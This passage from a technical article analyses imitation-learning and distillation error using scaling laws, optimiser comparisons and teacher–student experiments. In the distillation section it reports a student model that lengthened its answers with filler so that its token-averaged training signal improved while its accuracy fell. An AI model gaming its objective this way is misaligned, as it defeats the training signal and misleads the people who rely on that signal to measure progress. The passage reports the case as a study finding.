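Optimisation error is a less likely explanation, because the action error had nearly stopped falling by the end of training. It remains possible for the largest network, which had a higher action error with 300 demonstrations than the network with 219 million parameters.

Enlarging the network does not help if the information is missing before the network chooses an action. Wang and Yang make this distinction exact for log loss. If an encoder reduces the available history to a summary Z, the policy's average divergence from the expert is

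information about the expert's action that Z discards + the policy's average divergence from the best prediction based on Z.

At the junctions with an unreadable signal, the expert drives through 90 per cent of the time and gives way otherwise. The missing signal adds 0.33 nats of log loss per decision. If the policy also assigns a probability of 0.99 to driving through, instead of 0.9, the loss rises by another 0.14 nats. A more flexible output layer could remove the 0.14 nats, but only a better encoder or a new sensor could remove the 0.33.

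WorldToken allows a test of this kind because it normally compresses everything the robot observes at one moment into a single vector. Yang and colleagues compared it with a network of almost the same size that kept all 50 vectors. Keeping all 50 vectors raised success by 1.6 to 6.4 points and reduced the action error by at most 4.2 per cent. Compression therefore explains only a small part of the gap, although they trained the 50-vector version with only one seed.

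A similar test can mislead. When policies trained with ten moments of input could see only the current one, success fell by up to 22 points. The drop shows that these policies relied on their memory, but not how well a policy trained without memory would do, since such a policy might have learned to use other cues.

### What a scaling law can separate

A scaling law fits a formula to many training runs instead of comparing two. The standard formula for language models is

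loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derive it from a split like the one in supervised learning. E is the loss of the best possible predictor, A/N^α is the extra loss of the best network with N parameters, and B/D^β is what the training run adds to that. Their fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

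For a model with 10 billion parameters (N) trained on 200 billion tokens (D), E is 1.69, the N term is 0.16 and the D term is 0.28, which gives a loss of 2.13. Ten times the parameters would lower the N term to 0.07, and ten times the tokens would lower the D term to 0.15. The N term tracks misspecification, the D term tracks finite-sample error, and E is mostly the expert's own randomness, since people continue the same text in different ways. Each of these interpretations has an exception.

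**E can include misspecification error.** If all the networks lack the same sensor or see equally few frames, increasing N or D cannot remove the resulting loss, so the fit counts it as part of E. At the junctions E would be 0.33, even though an expert who sees the signals never acts at random. The N term covers only the misspecification that a larger network can remove.

**The number of parameters is a rough measure of capacity.** In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) cloned human players of the video game Bleeding Edge, using 8.6 years of play. One of their model designs turned each image into 540 tokens, and the other turned it into a single vector. With the same number of parameters, the 540-token design used about 556 times as much computation per action and could express more complicated policies.

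The two designs also differed in how much extra computation should go into a larger network. The best network size grew as C^0.32 for the token design and C^0.66 for the vector design, where C is total computation. Part of that difference comes from the fitting method, because Pearce and colleagues got an exponent of 0.47 for the vector design when they used the token design's method.

**The D term includes optimisation error.** Language models are usually trained on each token once, so more data also means more gradient updates. Hoffmann and colleagues say the term covers both the finite dataset and the single pass over it, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes it only as error from finite data.

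In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) show how much the search can matter by training models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. The last two columns show how many times more data AdamW, the standard optimiser, would need for the same effect in two families of models.

| Optimiser | Fitted E | Equivalent data, OLMo | Equivalent data, LLaMa |
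|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Muon | 1.90 | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 1.80 | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 2.00 | 2.57 | 1.75 |

E represents the expert's randomness, which cannot depend on the optimiser, yet its fitted value ranges from 1.80 to 2.11 across optimisers. One reason is that very different coefficients fit the same runs almost equally well. For AdamW, the fitted A was 4,966 with an uncertainty of 4,612. Volkova and colleagues got more stable results by using the same E, A, B and exponents for all optimisers and fitting only each optimiser's effect on the effective model size and effective data. The effective model size hardly changed, so the benefit of a better optimiser appeared almost entirely as an increase in effective data.

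They also derive the same formula for gradient descent on a simple quadratic loss that the learner knows exactly. That problem has no finite sample, so the term that shrinks with training is entirely optimisation error. A good fit to the formula therefore cannot show that data is the bottleneck. Separating optimisation error from finite-sample error requires runs that vary the number of updates and the number of distinct demonstrations independently.

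Forecasts from these fits can also be inaccurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the standard formula predicted the loss of larger runs poorly, and did worse as the difference in computation from the fitted runs grew. For models that predict what a robot's actions will do, *RoboJEPA* (2026) found that a more flexible curve had a half to a third of the error of a standard power law when extrapolated to networks larger than those used for the fit. E is especially uncertain because it describes unlimited data and parameters, far outside any experiment.

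The curves that Yang and colleagues fitted to WorldToken's action error have no constant term, so they imply that enough data would reduce the error to zero even for the smallest network. They fit well between 50 and 2,900 demonstrations per task, but they cannot show where misspecification would stop the improvement. According to its curve, the smallest network would need about 100 times as much data to halve its error.

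### When a lower loss does not mean a higher return

Scaling laws predict loss, but the gap between a policy and its expert is a difference in return. Pearce and colleagues argue that loss is a good substitute for return when training never repeats data. They reanalysed another team's clones of skilled policies in Atari games and NetHack, and found a correlation between loss and return stronger than −0.94 in every environment. They did not measure the return of their own clones in Bleeding Edge.

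Loss can correlate strongly with performance over a wide range of losses but hardly at all among the best models, which are the ones engineers have to choose between. In the kitchen tasks, when both policies had 2,900 demonstrations, the one with 649 million parameters had a lower action error than the one with 85 million (0.084 against 0.091), but its success rate was about one point lower. In Klask, better prediction did not measurably improve play. Loss can fall without any change in the few decisions that determine success.

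Loss is even harder to compare between datasets. Wang and Yang calculate an example in which a policy's divergence from the expert rises by 0.042 nats when it moves to new situations. Its log loss still falls by 0.065 nats, because the expert's actions there are 0.107 nats less random and so easier to predict. An engineer who saw only the loss would wrongly conclude that the policy copies the expert better in the new situations.

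### Capacity gaps in language models

Changing the teacher is easy in language-model distillation, so researchers can test why a better teacher sometimes makes a small student worse. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student by on-policy distillation, which raised the probability of tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did and lowered the probability of the others. The four teachers had 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, with or without extra reinforcement learning after their usual training.

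The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, produced the worst student, which stayed near 2 per cent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The smaller teacher with extra reinforcement learning produced the best final student. The teacher's size alone cannot explain the failure, because the other 4-billion-parameter teacher's student improved quickly before levelling off. Misspecification could still have contributed, since a small network may be unable to represent a larger one.

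Wang and colleagues propose a more direct measurement. For each answer the student writes, they average the teacher's log probability minus the student's over all tokens. They then subtract the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones. If the averages are −0.30 for right answers and −0.20 for wrong ones, the difference is −0.10, and training discourages right answers more than wrong ones. The difference stayed negative for the strongest teacher, but for the best teacher it started negative and later became positive.

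A negative difference shows that the teacher gives poor guidance on the student's current answers, but the student may still be able to represent the teacher. Briefly applying ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers can help to test this. If distillation then works with the same network, the earlier attempt failed because training started from a poor point. Wang and colleagues cite other work in which such preparation was effective, which suggests that at least some apparent capacity gaps are optimisation error.

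The objective can also fail. Averaging the teacher's signal over tokens lets a student dilute a bad score with filler. A total of −20 over 100 tokens averages −0.2, but adding 300 neutral tokens raises the average to −0.05. In one run, the answers grew to the maximum length and accuracy fell while the training signal kept improving. Limiting the size of each token's signal removed this behaviour, so the drop in accuracy came from objective mismatch and not from the student's capacity.

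A student can also copy its teacher well and still do badly because the teacher is wrong. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* models this mathematically, with a true task, a teacher that lacks one of the task's hidden factors, and a student. "Misspecification" here means the teacher's shortfall, not a limit of the student's policy class. As the missing factor becomes more important, the student's training and its error in mimicking the teacher do not change, but its error on the true task rises.

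Together, the student's imitation error and task error suggest why it falls short. If it imitates the teacher poorly and does the task poorly, its capacity may be too small, although scarce data or failed optimisation would produce the same result. If it imitates well but does the task poorly, the problem is the teacher, and a larger student would only copy the teacher's mistakes more accurately.

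The difference between the task error and the mimicry error equals the teacher's own error only when the student copies perfectly. Suppose the right answer is 1, the teacher gives 0.8 and the student gives 0.9. The student is 0.1 away from both, so the difference is zero even though the teacher's error is 0.2. An engineer should therefore measure the teacher's error directly whenever the right answers are available.
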